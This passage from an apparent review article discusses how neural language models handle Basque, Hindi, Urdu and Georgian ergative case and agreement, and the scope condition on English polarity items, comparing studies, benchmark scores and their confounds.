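| -ei (dative plural) | 65.0 | 47.3 | 24.2 |

The verb forms add between 7 and 18 points, so the network uses them to choose endings. But it does fairly well without them, because some words are more common in certain roles, and word order and the remaining endings also help. On the simpler task of detecting whether a word has one of these endings, hiding the verbs lowered F1 only from 93.4 to 92.0 percent.

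A network could use verbs crudely, by matching every noun to the nearest one. To test for this shortcut, Ravfogel and colleagues selected sentences with exactly two verbs, whose types make it clear which verb certain words belong to. The published results are for sentences containing "da" ("is").

| Ending | Nearest verb is the right one: recall | F1 | Nearest verb is the wrong one: recall | F1 |
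|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ak | 80.5 | 84.1 | 70.2 | 76.9 |
| -ek | 64.7 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 75.1 |

The network did worse when the wrong verb was nearer, though F1 differed by only 2 points for the suffix -ek. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that distance from the right verb also differed between the two groups, so they can't say which factor caused the drop.

The figures do rule out a strict nearest-verb rule. "Da" agrees with only one argument, a singular absolutive, so it can't agree with a noun ending in -ak or -ek. A network that always followed the nearest verb would never restore these endings when that verb was "da", but this one restored 70 percent of the -ak endings and 61 percent of the -ek endings. It may not have found the right verb each time, since it can often predict an ending without any verb.

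### What do the network's internal states contain?

The suffix -ak can mark a singular ergative or a plural absolutive, so a correct -ak doesn't show which of the two the network treated the noun as. To look for the difference, Ravfogel and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers on the network's internal state at each word. The sentences came from a parsed Basque corpus with case and number labelled by hand.

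Among -ak words for which the network had chosen the right ending, a classifier distinguished ergative from absolutive with 91.2 percent accuracy, compared with 65.4 percent for always choosing the more common case. This is the best evidence in the study that the network had learned something about roles, because the correct answer in training was "-ak" for both uses, so the network was not directly rewarded for separating them.

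This does not prove that the network has an ergative category, however. The state at a word also contains information about the word itself and the verbs around it, and the classifier may have combined these clues on its own. With two hidden layers, the classifier was considerably more powerful than Li and Kim's simple probe. Ravfogel and colleagues also did not change the states to test whether the network's choices depended on this information.

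Across all three cases, when the network had chosen the right ending, the classifiers identified case with 93.5 percent accuracy and number with 95.0 percent. When it had chosen the wrong one, they identified case with 69.7 percent accuracy and number with 74.7 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that much of the necessary information was present even when the network made a mistake. That may be too generous, because always guessing the most common case would score 61.7 percent on the words the network got right, and they give no such figure for the words it got wrong.

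Other classifiers predicted from the network's state at a word whether that word belonged to the nearest verb. In sentences with "da", a linear classifier was right 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for always giving the more common answer, and a classifier with one hidden layer reached 74.7 percent. The linear classifier scored 70.2 percent on words whose ending the network had restored correctly and only 56.2 percent on the others. This gap fits the idea that the network makes mistakes when it links a noun to the wrong verb, but hard sentences could cause both the network's errors and the classifier's.

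The network has therefore learned more than a nearest-verb shortcut, but the evidence that it has learned a general rule is weak. A network that relied on a mixture of typical roles for particular words, common word orders and partial links to the verbs would get similar scores.

### Changing English one property at a time

Basque differs from English in word order, case and agreement, and the training texts differ too. To separate these factors, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, made altered versions of English from a parsed newspaper corpus. In one, "The man eats the apples" becomes "The man the apples eats". They hid a verb and trained bidirectional LSTMs to predict whether its subject and object were singular or plural. The training set had only about 35,000 sentences, and the scores are averages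 over four runs.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested agreement. In all their versions of English, every verb except the hidden one carries endings for the number of both its subject and its object, as in "tookkarker", where "kar" marks a singular subject and "ker" a plural object. Networks trained to predict only the subject's number scored 94.7 percent, and those trained to predict only the object's number scored 88.9 percent. Training on both together raised these scores to 95.7 and 90.0 percent, and raised recall for objects from 81.8 to 85.4 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that learning to find one argument helps the network find the other. The gains are small, but they suggest that tracking several arguments is not what makes Basque hard.

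The English score of 94.7 percent is well below the 99 percent in Linzen and colleagues' study, which used more training sentences and covered only present-tense verbs. Such differences in data and task could also account for much of the apparent gap between languages, so the Basque results may be better than they look.

Word order had a larger effect. The table gives accuracy in percent, with S for subject, O for object and V for verb.

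| Order | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| SVO (as in English) | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| SOV (the usual description of Basque) | 90.6 | 79.2 |
| VOS | 89.5 | 84.0 |
| VSO | 95.1 | 82.8 |
| OSV | 93.6 | 78.9 |
| OVS | 95.7 | 83.7 |
| A random order for each sentence | 88.6 | 74.1 |

Among the fixed orders, subjects were hardest to predict in SOV and VOS, where the object comes between the subject and the verb and often acts as an attractor. The random order was hardest of all, but no learner could do well on it, because only word order shows who saw whom in a sentence like "the lawyer saw the doctor".

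Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether the networks favour the noun nearest the verb by training them on SOV and VOS sentences without objects. In such sentences, the verb could be agreeing with the nearest argument or with the argument in the subject position, which an object can separate from the verb. On test sentences whose object differed in number from the subject, the networks scored 60.3 percent in SOV and 48.3 percent in VOS. When the object and subject had the same number, they scored 92.8 and 94.0 percent.

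Ravfogel and colleagues call this strong evidence that the networks had learned to use the nearest argument. But a network that consistently did so would be wrong on nearly every sentence with an object of the opposite number, and these networks were right on about half of them. Both subject and object influenced their predictions, and neither consistently determined them. The networks were more accurate with attractors inside the subject, as in "The gap between winners and losers will grow", scoring 79.2 percent in SOV and 83.1 percent in VOS, so they weren't just counting nouns from the verb.

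### How much does case help, and what does syncretism cost?

Case endings helped most. Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the English plural endings with one of three systems:

- In the unambiguous system, every combination of role and number has its own ending.
- In the Basque-like system, singular subjects and plural objects share an ending.
- In the number-only system, the endings show whether an argument is singular or plural but not its role.

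Each cell gives accuracy for subjects and then for objects, in percent.

| Case system | Random order | VOS | OVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added endings | 88.6 / 74.1 | 89.5 / 84.0 | 95.7 / 83.7 |
| Number only | 96.0 / 86.1 | 96.9 / 93.6 | 99.6 / 96.8 |
| Basque-like | 99.3 / 93.6 | 99.1 / 97.1 | 99.4 / 97.8 |
| Unambiguous | 99.2 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 99.5 | 99.5 / 98.6 |

When word order was random, unambiguous case marking raised accuracy by 10.6 points for subjects and 24.6 for objects. Endings that marked only number still raised it by 7.4 and 12 points. These endings attach only to the head of each argument, so they help the network distinguish the noun the verb agrees with from the other nouns in the phrase.

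A network can score high when nouns have case endings without having a better grasp of structure. If a sentence has one verb and one noun with the ending for a singular subject, the network can simply detect that ending. The 2018 study made the same point about Basque.

Syncretism had a small effect by comparison. On subjects, the model did as well with the Basque-like system as with the unambiguous one. On objects, it did worse by 5.1 points in random order, 2.4 in VOS and 0.8 in OVS. The shared ending therefore lowers scores more when word order is uninformative, as is partly the case in Basque. But 5 points is not a large loss, and altered English, unlike Basque, keeps its subjects in the sentence. The low ergative score in Basque is therefore more likely due to missing ergatives than to the ambiguity of -ak.

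Evidence from other languages is mixed. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, measured how much a plural attractor lowers a model's surprisal at a wrong plural verb. In English phrases such as "the statue in the elves' gardens", the plural "gardens", whose form could also be a subject, lowered surprisal by 2.0, while the plural "elves'", whose form could not, lowered it by only 0.5. "Gardens" is also closer to the verb, which may explain some of the difference. In German, the effect was about the same with the article "die", which could belong to a subject, as with "den", which could not (0.60 and 0.66).

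Case also helps translation systems, including transformers. Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, adapted the 2019 method to translate altered English into French. With 1.9 million training sentences, free word order made the translations only slightly worse, because the meaning usually shows who did what. In "The president thanks the minister", however, either noun could be the subject. When word order was free, the systems could recover the roles in such sentences only with case endings. With 100,000 training sentences or fewer, fixed-order languages still gave better translations overall.

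### Is the ergative pattern itself hard?

None of the altered versions of English is ergative. Even the Basque-like system uses the same endings for the subjects of transitive and intransitive verbs, so the 2019 study can't show whether the ergative pattern contributed to the difficulty of Basque. The altered versions also keep other features of English, such as the order of adjectives and nouns. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) avoids that problem by using fully artificial languages.

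Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, compared the two patterns directly, using small GPT-2 transformers instead of recurrent networks. They extracted the meanings of English sentences and expressed them in 96 artificial languages, with about 4.1 million sentences in each. Half the languages add the ending -ca to the object of a transitive verb, while the other half are ergative and add it to the subject. The models learned only by predicting words, and the table shows their average accuracy, in percent, on minimal pairs for 34 grammatical phenomena.

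| Order | Ending on the object | Ending on the transitive subject (ergative) |
|---|---|---|
| SVO | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| SOV | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| VOS | 86.2 | 89.0 |

The ergative pattern was harder in SVO and SOV but easier in VOS. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld think this depends on how much transitive and intransitive clauses have in common. In SVO, both kinds of clause begin with a bare noun and a verb if the ending goes on the object, but they differ from the first word if it goes on the transitive subject. In VOS, they begin alike only with the ergative pattern.

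The models also learned a role more easily when it had an ending. They were better at marking transitive subjects in the ergative languages and objects in the others. In SOV, the order closest to Basque, the ergative pattern lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. The verbs in these languages don't agree with their arguments, so that figure reflects case and word order but not the difficulty of choosing a Basque auxiliary.

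## Do transformers learn ergative patterns in Basque, Hindi and Georgian?

Basque puts the ergative ending on transitive subjects in every tense. Hindi and Georgian have split ergativity, meaning they use the ergative only in some clauses, so a model also has to learn which clauses take it.

In Hindi, the subject takes "ne" only if the verb is perfective and has an object. Kryvosheieva and Levy give the habitual sentence "sā̃ṛ inkī gājar khātā hai" ("The bull eats their carrot"), which has no "ne". Replacing "khātā" with the perfective "khāyā" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because "sā̃ṛ" ("bull") would then need "ne" after it.

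Georgian has three case patterns, and the verb's tense, aspect and mood together determine which one applies. The examples come from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026).

| Verb form | Subject | Object | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or future | nominative | dative | mama sakhls ashenebs | Father builds a house |
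| Past | ergative | nominative | mamam sakhli aashena | Father built a house |
| Perfect | dative | nominative | mamas sakhli aushenebia | Father has (evidently) built a house |

The father is the builder in all three sentences, but the word for "father" has a different form in each. The nominative marks the subject in the first sentence and the object in the other two, so a model can't rely on it to identify the subject.

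### Basque auxiliaries and the wrong argument

Kryvosheieva and Levy used the same 18 models as in their Swahili tests, which have between 178 million and 176 billion parameters. They again made 1,000 pairs per test suite by filling templates from a vocabulary of about 300 words for each language. Ten native speakers judged a sample, and all eight Basque suites and all six Hindi suites passed this check.

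The Basque suites cover clauses with only a subject and clauses that add a direct object, an indirect object, or both. Each suite tests whether the auxiliary agrees with one of these arguments. For example, "Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen" ("The salesman prepared the tomatoes") tests agreement with the object. The wrong version ends in "zuen", which would need a singular object.

The "-it-" in "zituen" marks the plural object. If the sentence had several salesmen, a model that mistook "-it-" for a plural subject marker would still choose "zituen". Kryvosheieva and Levy therefore always gave the tested argument a different grammatical number from the others. With one salesman and several tomatoes, this model chooses "zuen" and fails. It would fail every pair in the suite this way, and so score zero rather than 50 percent.

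The pairs do not rule out every shortcut. When a singular subject has a plural object, both nouns end in -ak. When a plural subject has a singular object, the subject ends in -ek and the object in -a. A model could pass by linking each pattern of endings to an auxiliary. Each sentence also has only one verb, so the model never has to work out which verb a noun belongs to, unlike the LSTM that Ravfogel and colleagues tested on Wikipedia sentences.

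Average accuracy on Basque was 74.1 percent. Eight of the 18 model versions did significantly better than chance on every suite, and the best, mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 92.6 percent. The models struggled most with sentences containing an indirect object. In every suite with such sentences, at least one model scored significantly below chance, even when the suite tested agreement with the subject or the direct object. This happened in only one suite without an indirect object. A model could score this low by matching the auxiliary to the wrong argument or by preferring a common auxiliary to a rare one.

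Kryvosheieva and Levy think indirect objects are hard for models because they are rare. A parsed Basque corpus contains 8,595 subjects and 7,508 direct objects but only 1,021 indirect objects. Kryvosheieva and Levy also argue that a model can't apply what it has learned from other clauses, because clauses with an indirect object use a separate set of auxiliaries. This is slightly too strong, since the ending -te marks a plural ergative both in "dute" ("they have it") and in "diote" ("they have it to him or her"). But a model that splits the two words into different pieces may not detect the shared ending.

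One model offers a rough check on the role of training data. The XGLM version with 4.5 billion parameters was trained on 0.35 gibibytes of Basque, compared with at least 2 gibibytes for BLOOM and XLM-R. It did worse than all the other XGLM versions, including much smaller ones, on seven of the eight Basque suites. However, it was also trained on 134 languages instead of 30, which could also have made it worse.

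Model size helped most with the subject's number in clauses with both a direct and an indirect object, where accuracy rose by 3.5 points per billion parameters in XGLM and by 1.4 in mGPT. But the small mGPT did better on Basque than both the 13-billion-parameter mGPT and the largest BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

### Hindi verbs after "ne"

In three of the Hindi suites, the subject has "ne", so the verb should be perfective. The other three omit "ne", so the verb should be habitual. The object between the subject and the verb is "carrot", "their carrot" or "their friend's carrot".

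The models averaged 87.3 percent accuracy, and all but one did significantly better than chance on every suite. The largest XLM-R, with 10.7 billion parameters, reached 93.1 percent. Longer objects did not lower accuracy, but longer phrases did in the Swahili suites.

Multilingual BERT was the exception. It scored significantly below chance on all three suites with "ne" because it favored habitual verbs even there. A model that always chose the habitual would score zero on these suites and 100 percent on the others. Testing only sentences without "ne" would have made it look as if this biased model had learned the rule.

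Counts from a parsed Hindi corpus don't support frequency as an explanation, because perfective verbs are more common than habitual ones. Kryvosheieva and Levy found 641 perfectives and 515 habituals overall, and 284 perfectives and 190 habituals in clauses with subject-object-verb order. Frequency could still be the cause if Hindi Wikipedia, which the model was trained on, uses more habitual verbs than this corpus.

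The suites test only part of the Hindi rule. Every test sentence has an object, so a model can pass without having learned that "ne" requires one. A model can also pass by choosing a perfective verb whenever "ne" occurs earlier in the sentence. A test could rule this out by putting "ne" inside a relative clause and following it with a habitual main verb, as tests of polarity items do with a misplaced "no". The high scores therefore show that models link "ne" to perfective verbs, but not that they use sentence structure to do so.

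Jain and Vaidya (2025) tested whether models distinguish verbs that can take an object from verbs that can't in *A Benchmark for Hindi Verb-Argument Structure Alternations*. The test pairs are Hindi counterparts of "Tina cut the wood" and the ungrammatical "Tina disappeared the wood", with variants that test verb forms and case marking. A model trained only on Hindi to fill in hidden words did best, while models that predict the next word did poorly. Models may therefore learn the link between "ne" and aspect better than they learn which verbs are transitive.

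### Larger models on Urdu

Urdu has the same split as Hindi. Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *UrBLiMP*, tested 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters on pairs based on a parsed corpus and other real Urdu text. Three of their tests concern ergative clauses:

- *Aspect.* After a subject with "ne", the verb should be perfective and not habitual.
- *Agreement with the object.* A perfective verb agrees with its object instead of its subject. In "ek kisān ne cār aikaṛ gandum boī" ("One farmer sowed four acres of wheat"), the verb "boī" is feminine because "gandum" ("wheat") is. The masculine "boyā", which would match the farmer, is wrong.
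- *Objects with "ko".* If the object has the marker "ko", the verb agrees with neither noun and is masculine singular.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column of scores is an average over ten models without instruction tuning, including the four shown separately.

| Test | Average of ten models | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | Urdu speakers |
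|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | 97.0 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Agreement with the object | 86.1 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| Objects with "ko" | 89.6 | 82.9 | 97.3 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 97.9 |

Models appear to have almost solved the aspect test, but the correct verb is perfective in every pair, so a model that always favored perfective verbs would get a perfect score. The Hindi suites are better here because they test both directions.

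The other two tests are more informative together, because a model that always chose the masculine verb would pass the "ko" test but fail on sentences like the one about the farmer. The smaller Llama model scored 97.3 percent on the "ko" test and 79.0 percent on the other, so it may favor the masculine verb. The larger Llama and the largest Gemma scored above 90 percent on both, which always choosing the masculine verb can't explain if the farmer sentence is typical of its test.

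Agreement with the object does not seem harder than agreement with the subject. The same ten models averaged only 80.9 percent when the verb had to match the gender of its subject, although some of those sentences had many words between the subject and the verb.

A later version of the study, by Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2026), adds GPT-4o. With prompts designed to draw on grammatical knowledge, the model came close to human accuracy on ergativity and averaged 97.4 percent across the benchmark's ten phenomena. Because these scores come from prompting, they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

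### Georgian nouns in three cases

Gallagher and Heyer made 370 tests from a parsed Georgian corpus of 3,013 sentences. They hid one noun in each test sentence and had models choose between its nominative, ergative and dative forms. A model was right only if it gave the correct form the highest probability of the three, so chance is one third. The corpus had so few ergative nouns that a native speaker had to help create more examples.

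Five of the seven models fill in hidden words and can use the verb whether it comes before or after the hidden word. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on only the hidden noun in transitive clauses. The correct case is in brackets, and each column covers 50 sentences.

| Model | Past subject (ergative) | Perfect subject (dative) | Present object (dative) | Present subject (nominative) | Past object (nominative) | Perfect object (nominative) |
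|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT-BERT-ka | 40 | 74 | 70 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 34 | 54 | 56 | 94 | 94 | 98 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 26 | 56 | 52 | 96 | 84 | 96 |
| RemBERT | 14 | 28 | 20 | 72 | 72 | 56 |
| Multilingual BERT | 8 | 36 | 42 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

All five models did worst on ergative subjects, and three scored below one third on them. The best model, HPLT-BERT-ka, is one of the two smallest, along with multilingual BERT, and the only one trained solely on Georgian.

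HPLT-BERT-ka also splits the tested nouns into the fewest pieces, 1.4 on average, while multilingual BERT splits them into 4.1. Gallagher and Heyer found no significant correlation between the number of pieces and performance. But the five models' ranking on ergative subjects nearly matches their ranking by number of pieces, with only the two versions of XLM-RoBERTa out of order. Five models are too few to tell whether word splitting or the choice of training languages matters more.

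### A missing rule or a bias against a rare form?

A model could detect that a clause calls for the ergative and still score below chance, because it predicts the much more common nominative instead. In the corpus that Gallagher and Heyer used, the nominative appears 11,438 times and the ergative 475 times, a ratio of 24 to 1.

The object tests show that the models respond to the type of clause. They chose the nominative for 89 percent of past objects, where it is correct, but for only about 43 percent of present objects, where the dative is correct. If they ignored the type of clause, the two rates would be the same. The 43 percent is calculated from the models' 48 percent accuracy on present objects and the 83 percent of dative errors in which they chose the nominative.

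The models might have done this without using the verb. Each of these clauses has one nominative noun, so a model could choose a nominative object whenever the subject is in another case. The subject tests are stricter because past and perfect clauses both have a nominative object, so a model that relied on the object's case could not tell which needs an ergative subject and which needs a dative one. The next table gives estimates of how often the models chose each form, based on their accuracy and the average distribution of their errors.

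| Clause | Correct case of the subject | Nominative chosen | Ergative chosen | Dative chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | nominative | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Past | ergative | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Perfect | dative | 42% | 8% | 50% |

The models chose the ergative about three times as often in past clauses as in perfect ones, and the dative far more often in perfect clauses. They must have used something besides the object's case, most likely the verb. They had learned part of the rule, but in past clauses they still chose the nominative more often than the ergative.

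In Gallagher and Heyer's plots, the correct form had the highest average probability in all seven sets of tests, including the ergative one. The ergative could have the highest average and still be less probable than another form in most sentences, because a few sentences where a model gives it a high probability can raise the average. The ergative's average probability when it was correct was only 0.008, compared with 0.030 for the nominative and 0.029 for the dative.

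The low ergative scores therefore look more like a weak rule combined with a strong bias than like no rule. Comparing the probability of the same ergative noun in a past clause and a present clause could separate these explanations, because the rarity of the form would cancel out.

### Why Hindi looks easier than Georgian

The two tests ask opposite questions. The Hindi test shows the model the subject's case and asks for the verb, while the Georgian test shows the verb and asks for the case. This affects how much frequency matters. By the rules of probability,

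odds of the right form = (frequency of the right form ÷ frequency of the wrong form) × strength of the clue

where the strength of the clue is how many times more often it occurs with the right form than with the wrong one. Suppose that a model has learned a clue of strength 10 in both languages. In Hindi, perfective and habitual verbs are about equally common, so after "ne" the odds are 641 ÷ 515 × 10, or about 12 to 1 in favour of the right verb. In Georgian, the odds of the ergative against the nominative are 475 ÷ 11,438 × 10, or about 0.4, so the wrong form is more than twice as likely. With a clue of the same strength, the model would pass the Hindi test and fail the Georgian one.

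These figures only illustrate the effect, because overall counts don't show how common a form is in a given position. Another difference is that Hindi "ne" is always the same short word, while Georgian attaches its ergative ending to the noun. As a result, "ne" appears constantly in training text, but the ergative form of a particular Georgian noun may appear only a few times.

Gallagher and Heyer attribute the differences in accuracy to case frequency, since both fall from nominative to dative to ergative. With only three cases, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. Frequency explains the size of the differences less well. The dative appears 10,034 times in the training corpus, almost as often as the nominative, yet average accuracy was 49 percent on datives and 89 percent on nominatives. One possible reason is that many of those datives are neither subjects nor direct objects,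 so the total overstates how often the dative appears in the roles that the test covers.

Choosing a case can be hard even in a language that isn't ergative, such as Lithuanian. Jakubauskaitė and Alhama's *Evaluating Large Language Models on Lithuanian Grammatical Cases* found accuracies between 66 and 85 percent on 305 pairs. As in Georgian, a monolingual model did better than multilingual ones.

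Experiments with invented languages also suggest that models have no general difficulty marking subjects. In Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's languages, small transformers averaged 96.6 percent on marking transitive subjects, and they scored higher in the half of the languages that were ergative. In that half, the ergative ending appears on every transitive subject, whatever the tense, so it is regular and common.

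*Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) examines languages that mark only some subjects or objects, depending on their meaning. Human languages with such systems mark objects more often than subjects, but the GPT-2 models did not show this tendency. The Georgian results are therefore more likely due to a rare form and limited training text than to a built-in bias against marking subjects.

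### Scoring the whole sentence

The other two Georgian models, GPT2-geo and mGPT-ka, predict each word from the words before it. Georgian verbs often come last, so these models can't use the verb when they predict the noun. Gallagher and Heyer therefore compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Ergative nouns are rare, so they lower a sentence's probability, but a past verb should be more likely after an ergative subject than after a nominative one. If a model's probabilities matched the corpus counts, the ergative would add about 4.6 bits of surprisal, which the rest of the sentence would have to offset.

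By this measure, mGPT-ka chose the right form for 84 percent of ergative subjects and 78 percent of dative ones. It scored between 97 and 100 percent on everything else. GPT2-geo got 16 percent of ergative subjects right. mGPT-ka has 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT2-geo, but the two models also learned from different text, so size may not fully explain the gap.

Gallagher and Heyer also applied whole-sentence scoring to the five models that fill in hidden words. HPLT-BERT-ka fell from 100 to 54 percent on present subjects and from 40 to 18 percent on ergative ones, but RemBERT improved from 14 to 26 percent on ergative subjects. The models and sentences were the same, so the differences must come from the scoring.

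Since these models don't directly give a probability for a sentence, Gallagher and Heyer built one up from left to right. If the model scores the noun without seeing the later words, it can't use the verb that determines the case. The wrong noun can also unpredictably change the probabilities of the words after it. In an earlier thesis, *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Transformers via Treebank Querying* (2025), Gallagher recommended avoiding sentence probabilities altogether.

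For these five models, the scores for the hidden noun are therefore the reliable ones. The 84 percent for mGPT-ka and the 40 percent for HPLT-BERT-ka cannot be compared directly, because they come from different methods.

The high score of mGPT-ka still suggests that a transformer can learn much of the Georgian system from text. But memorization may have raised the score, since the test sentences come from an existing corpus that could have been in the model's training data. Gallagher's thesis tried to control for this by also testing models on grammatical but implausible sentences. Across Polish, German and Georgian, models scored somewhat lower on these but still did well in most cases. The Georgian part of that experiment covered only models that fill in hidden words, not mGPT-ka, so it can't show how much of mGPT-ka's score comes from memorization.

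## Do recurrent networks respect the structural condition on negative polarity items?

The Hindi tests did not show whether models use the position of "ne". English polarity items allow a stricter test, because the negative word must come before "ever" or "any" and have that word in its scope, which Marvin and Linzen define by c-command. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example "Any cookies haven't been eaten", which is ungrammatical because "any" comes before the negation.

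A model could learn parts of this rule without the rest.

| What a model could learn | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity items need a licensor | Mary hasn't eaten any cookies | Mary has eaten any cookies |
| Only certain words are licensors | No students have ever lived here | Most students have ever lived here |
| The licensor must be in the right position | No bill that the senator likes has ever found support | The bill that no senator likes has ever found support |

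A network that predicts polarity items after any earlier negative word would get the first two pairs right, but this strategy would not help it with the third. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) also treats the set of licensing contexts and the structural relation as separate things for a model to learn.

### Taking the negation away

Jumelet and Hupkes searched 11.2 million parsed sentences from Google Books for "any" and six related words, such as "anything" and "anymore". They found about 112,000 sentences in which "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" licensed one of these words. They then used four versions of each sentence to test the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia.

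| | With "any" | With "some" |
|---|---|---|
| Original negation | Bill did not buy any books | Bill did not buy some books |
| Negation removed | Bill did buy any books | Bill did buy some books |

"Bill did buy any books" is ungrammatical, and "Bill did not buy some books" is acceptable only on certain readings. Where the licensor was "nobody", they replaced it with "everybody". They left "anymore" out of this comparison because it has no counterpart with "some".

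The network strongly preferred "any" in the negative sentences to "any" in the rewritten ones. But when Jumelet and Hupkes took out the polarity item, removing the negation still made the sentences less likely in 92.7 percent of cases. The originals were real sentences, while a rewritten beginning such as "Bill did buy" is often unusual in itself. A comparison of whole sentences therefore favours the original even if the network has learned nothing about polarity items.

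Comparing "any" with "some" after the same words avoids this problem. The network gave "any" a much higher probability than "some" when the negation was present, but gave "some" the higher probability in about 81 percent of the sentences without it. Since the other words stayed the same, this reversal is good evidence that the network had learned to predict "any" after a negation.

The effect weakened as the distance between the negation and the polarity item grew. Jumelet and Hupkes point out that long distances are also rare in their corpus, where 47.2 percent of the polarity items come two positions after their licensor. However, the experiment doesn't test the structural condition, because the rewritten sentences all remove the negation instead of moving it to a position where it cannot license "any".

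### Does the network record where the scope ends?

Jumelet and Hupkes instead looked for scope in the LSTM's internal state. They trained a linear classifier on the state after each word to sort the words into five groups: words before the scope, the licensor, words inside the scope, the polarity item, and words after the scope.

Using the LSTM's states, the classifier labelled 89.7 percent of the words correctly and got every word right in 56.8 percent of the sentences. A similar classifier that received only a combination of ordinary word vectors, with no language model, labelled 72.5 percent of the words correctly and got every word right in 22.1 percent of the sentences. The LSTM had clearly added information about sentence structure.

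The classifier was almost always right about licensors and polarity items, which it could recognise from the words themselves. It did worst on words after the scope, labelling 75.2 percent correctly, and its most common mistake was to label them as inside it. These are the words that matter for the structural condition, because a network that treats the scope as still open will predict polarity items where they are ungrammatical.

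Even the correct labels may not reflect a general ability to identify scope. In every example Jumelet and Hupkes print, the scope ends at a comma or the word "and". A classifier could find such boundaries from signs that a clause has ended. In "The bill that no senator likes has ever found support", the scope ends after "likes", with no punctuation or conjunction to mark it.

### Moving the negation into a relative clause

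Marvin and Linzen did move the negation. In their harder pairs, like the one about authors and security guards, "no" is either on the subject or in the relative clause. Their LSTM, which was the same size as Jumelet and Hupkes' and trained on the same 90 million words, scored only 41 percent on these pairs and 40 percent on simple ones. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues later repeated the test with better results in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019). The table gives accuracy in percent, and both studies scored whole sentences.

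| Model | "No students" or "Most students" | "No" on the subject or in the relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word counts (Marvin and Linzen) | 6 | 60 |
| LSTM (Marvin and Linzen) | 40 | 41 |
| LSTM also trained on grammatical labels (Marvin and Linzen) | 48 | 73 |
| LSTM (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 96 | 75 |
| Small LSTM, a fifth of the text (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 93 | 82 |
| Network that builds phrase trees, a fifth of the text (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 28 | 78 |
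| People (Marvin and Linzen) | 98 | 81 |

The first LSTM scored low partly because of how it was trained. Kuncoro and colleagues got better results with the same text and number of units, and they attribute the improvement to differences in optimisation and code. Accuracy also varies by chance, which a single score doesn't show. When they trained each network ten times with different random starting values, the LSTM's accuracy on the relative-clause pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points.

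The scores also depend on word sequences that have nothing to do with polarity. A model based on five-word counts got only 6 percent of the simple pairs right, probably because "no students" is rarer than "most students". It got 60 percent of the relative-clause pairs right because sequences such as "that the" and "the chef" are more common than "that no" and "no chef". The network that builds phrase trees scored 28 percent on the simple pairs but averaged 95 percent on subject–verb agreement, so poor handling of sentence structure probably doesn't explain its low score.

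Marvin and Linzen were aware of this problem. When they plotted the probability of each word, their LSTM seemed to distinguish the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones at the polarity item, but the difference was too small to outweigh the probabilities of the other words. So 40 percent understates what the network had learned about polarity items, and the 75 percent on relative-clause pairs may overstate what the later LSTM had learned about position.

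Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* by measuring surprisal only at the polarity item. They wrote 26 sets of sentences about bills and senators in the two-by-two design, with "no" on the subject, in the relative clause, in both or in neither. They tested the LSTM that Jumelet and Hupkes had used and a much larger one trained on about 800 million words.

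In both networks, "no" on the subject lowered the surprisal of "ever" and "any", as it should. But "no" in the relative clause also lowered it, although "no" cannot license either word from there. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) report in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* that the misplaced "no" had at least as large an effect as the correct one. The network with far more units, trained on nearly nine times as much text, still made this error.

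Distance may explain why the misplaced "no" had such a strong effect. Three words separate "no" from "ever" in "The bill that no senator likes has ever", compared with six in "No bill that the senator likes has ever". Jumelet and Hupkes had found that a licensor's influence fades with distance. A network that responds to any earlier negation, and more strongly to a recent one, would produce both results.

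### Why the studies seemed to disagree

Jumelet and Hupkes concluded that an English LSTM related polarity items to their licensors and appeared to be sensitive to scope. Futrell and colleagues tested the same LSTM along with other networks, and concluded that none of them had learned the licensing condition. The disagreement therefore can't be due to a difference in the LSTM tested.

The results differ because the studies changed their test sentences in different ways. Jumelet and Hupkes removed the negation, so their probability tests measured whether the network expects a polarity item more when there is a licensor. Futrell and colleagues moved the negation, which tests whether its position matters. A network that expects "ever" and "any" whenever a negative word appears earlier in the sentence passes the first test but fails the second. The classifier results don't contradict this, because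 a network can store information about scope without using it properly to predict the next word.

The evidence therefore suggests that this LSTM had learned that polarity items occur with negation but had not learned the structural condition. Marvin and Linzen's results looked worse than both because their network was less well trained and their scoring hid some of what it had learned about the association with negation.

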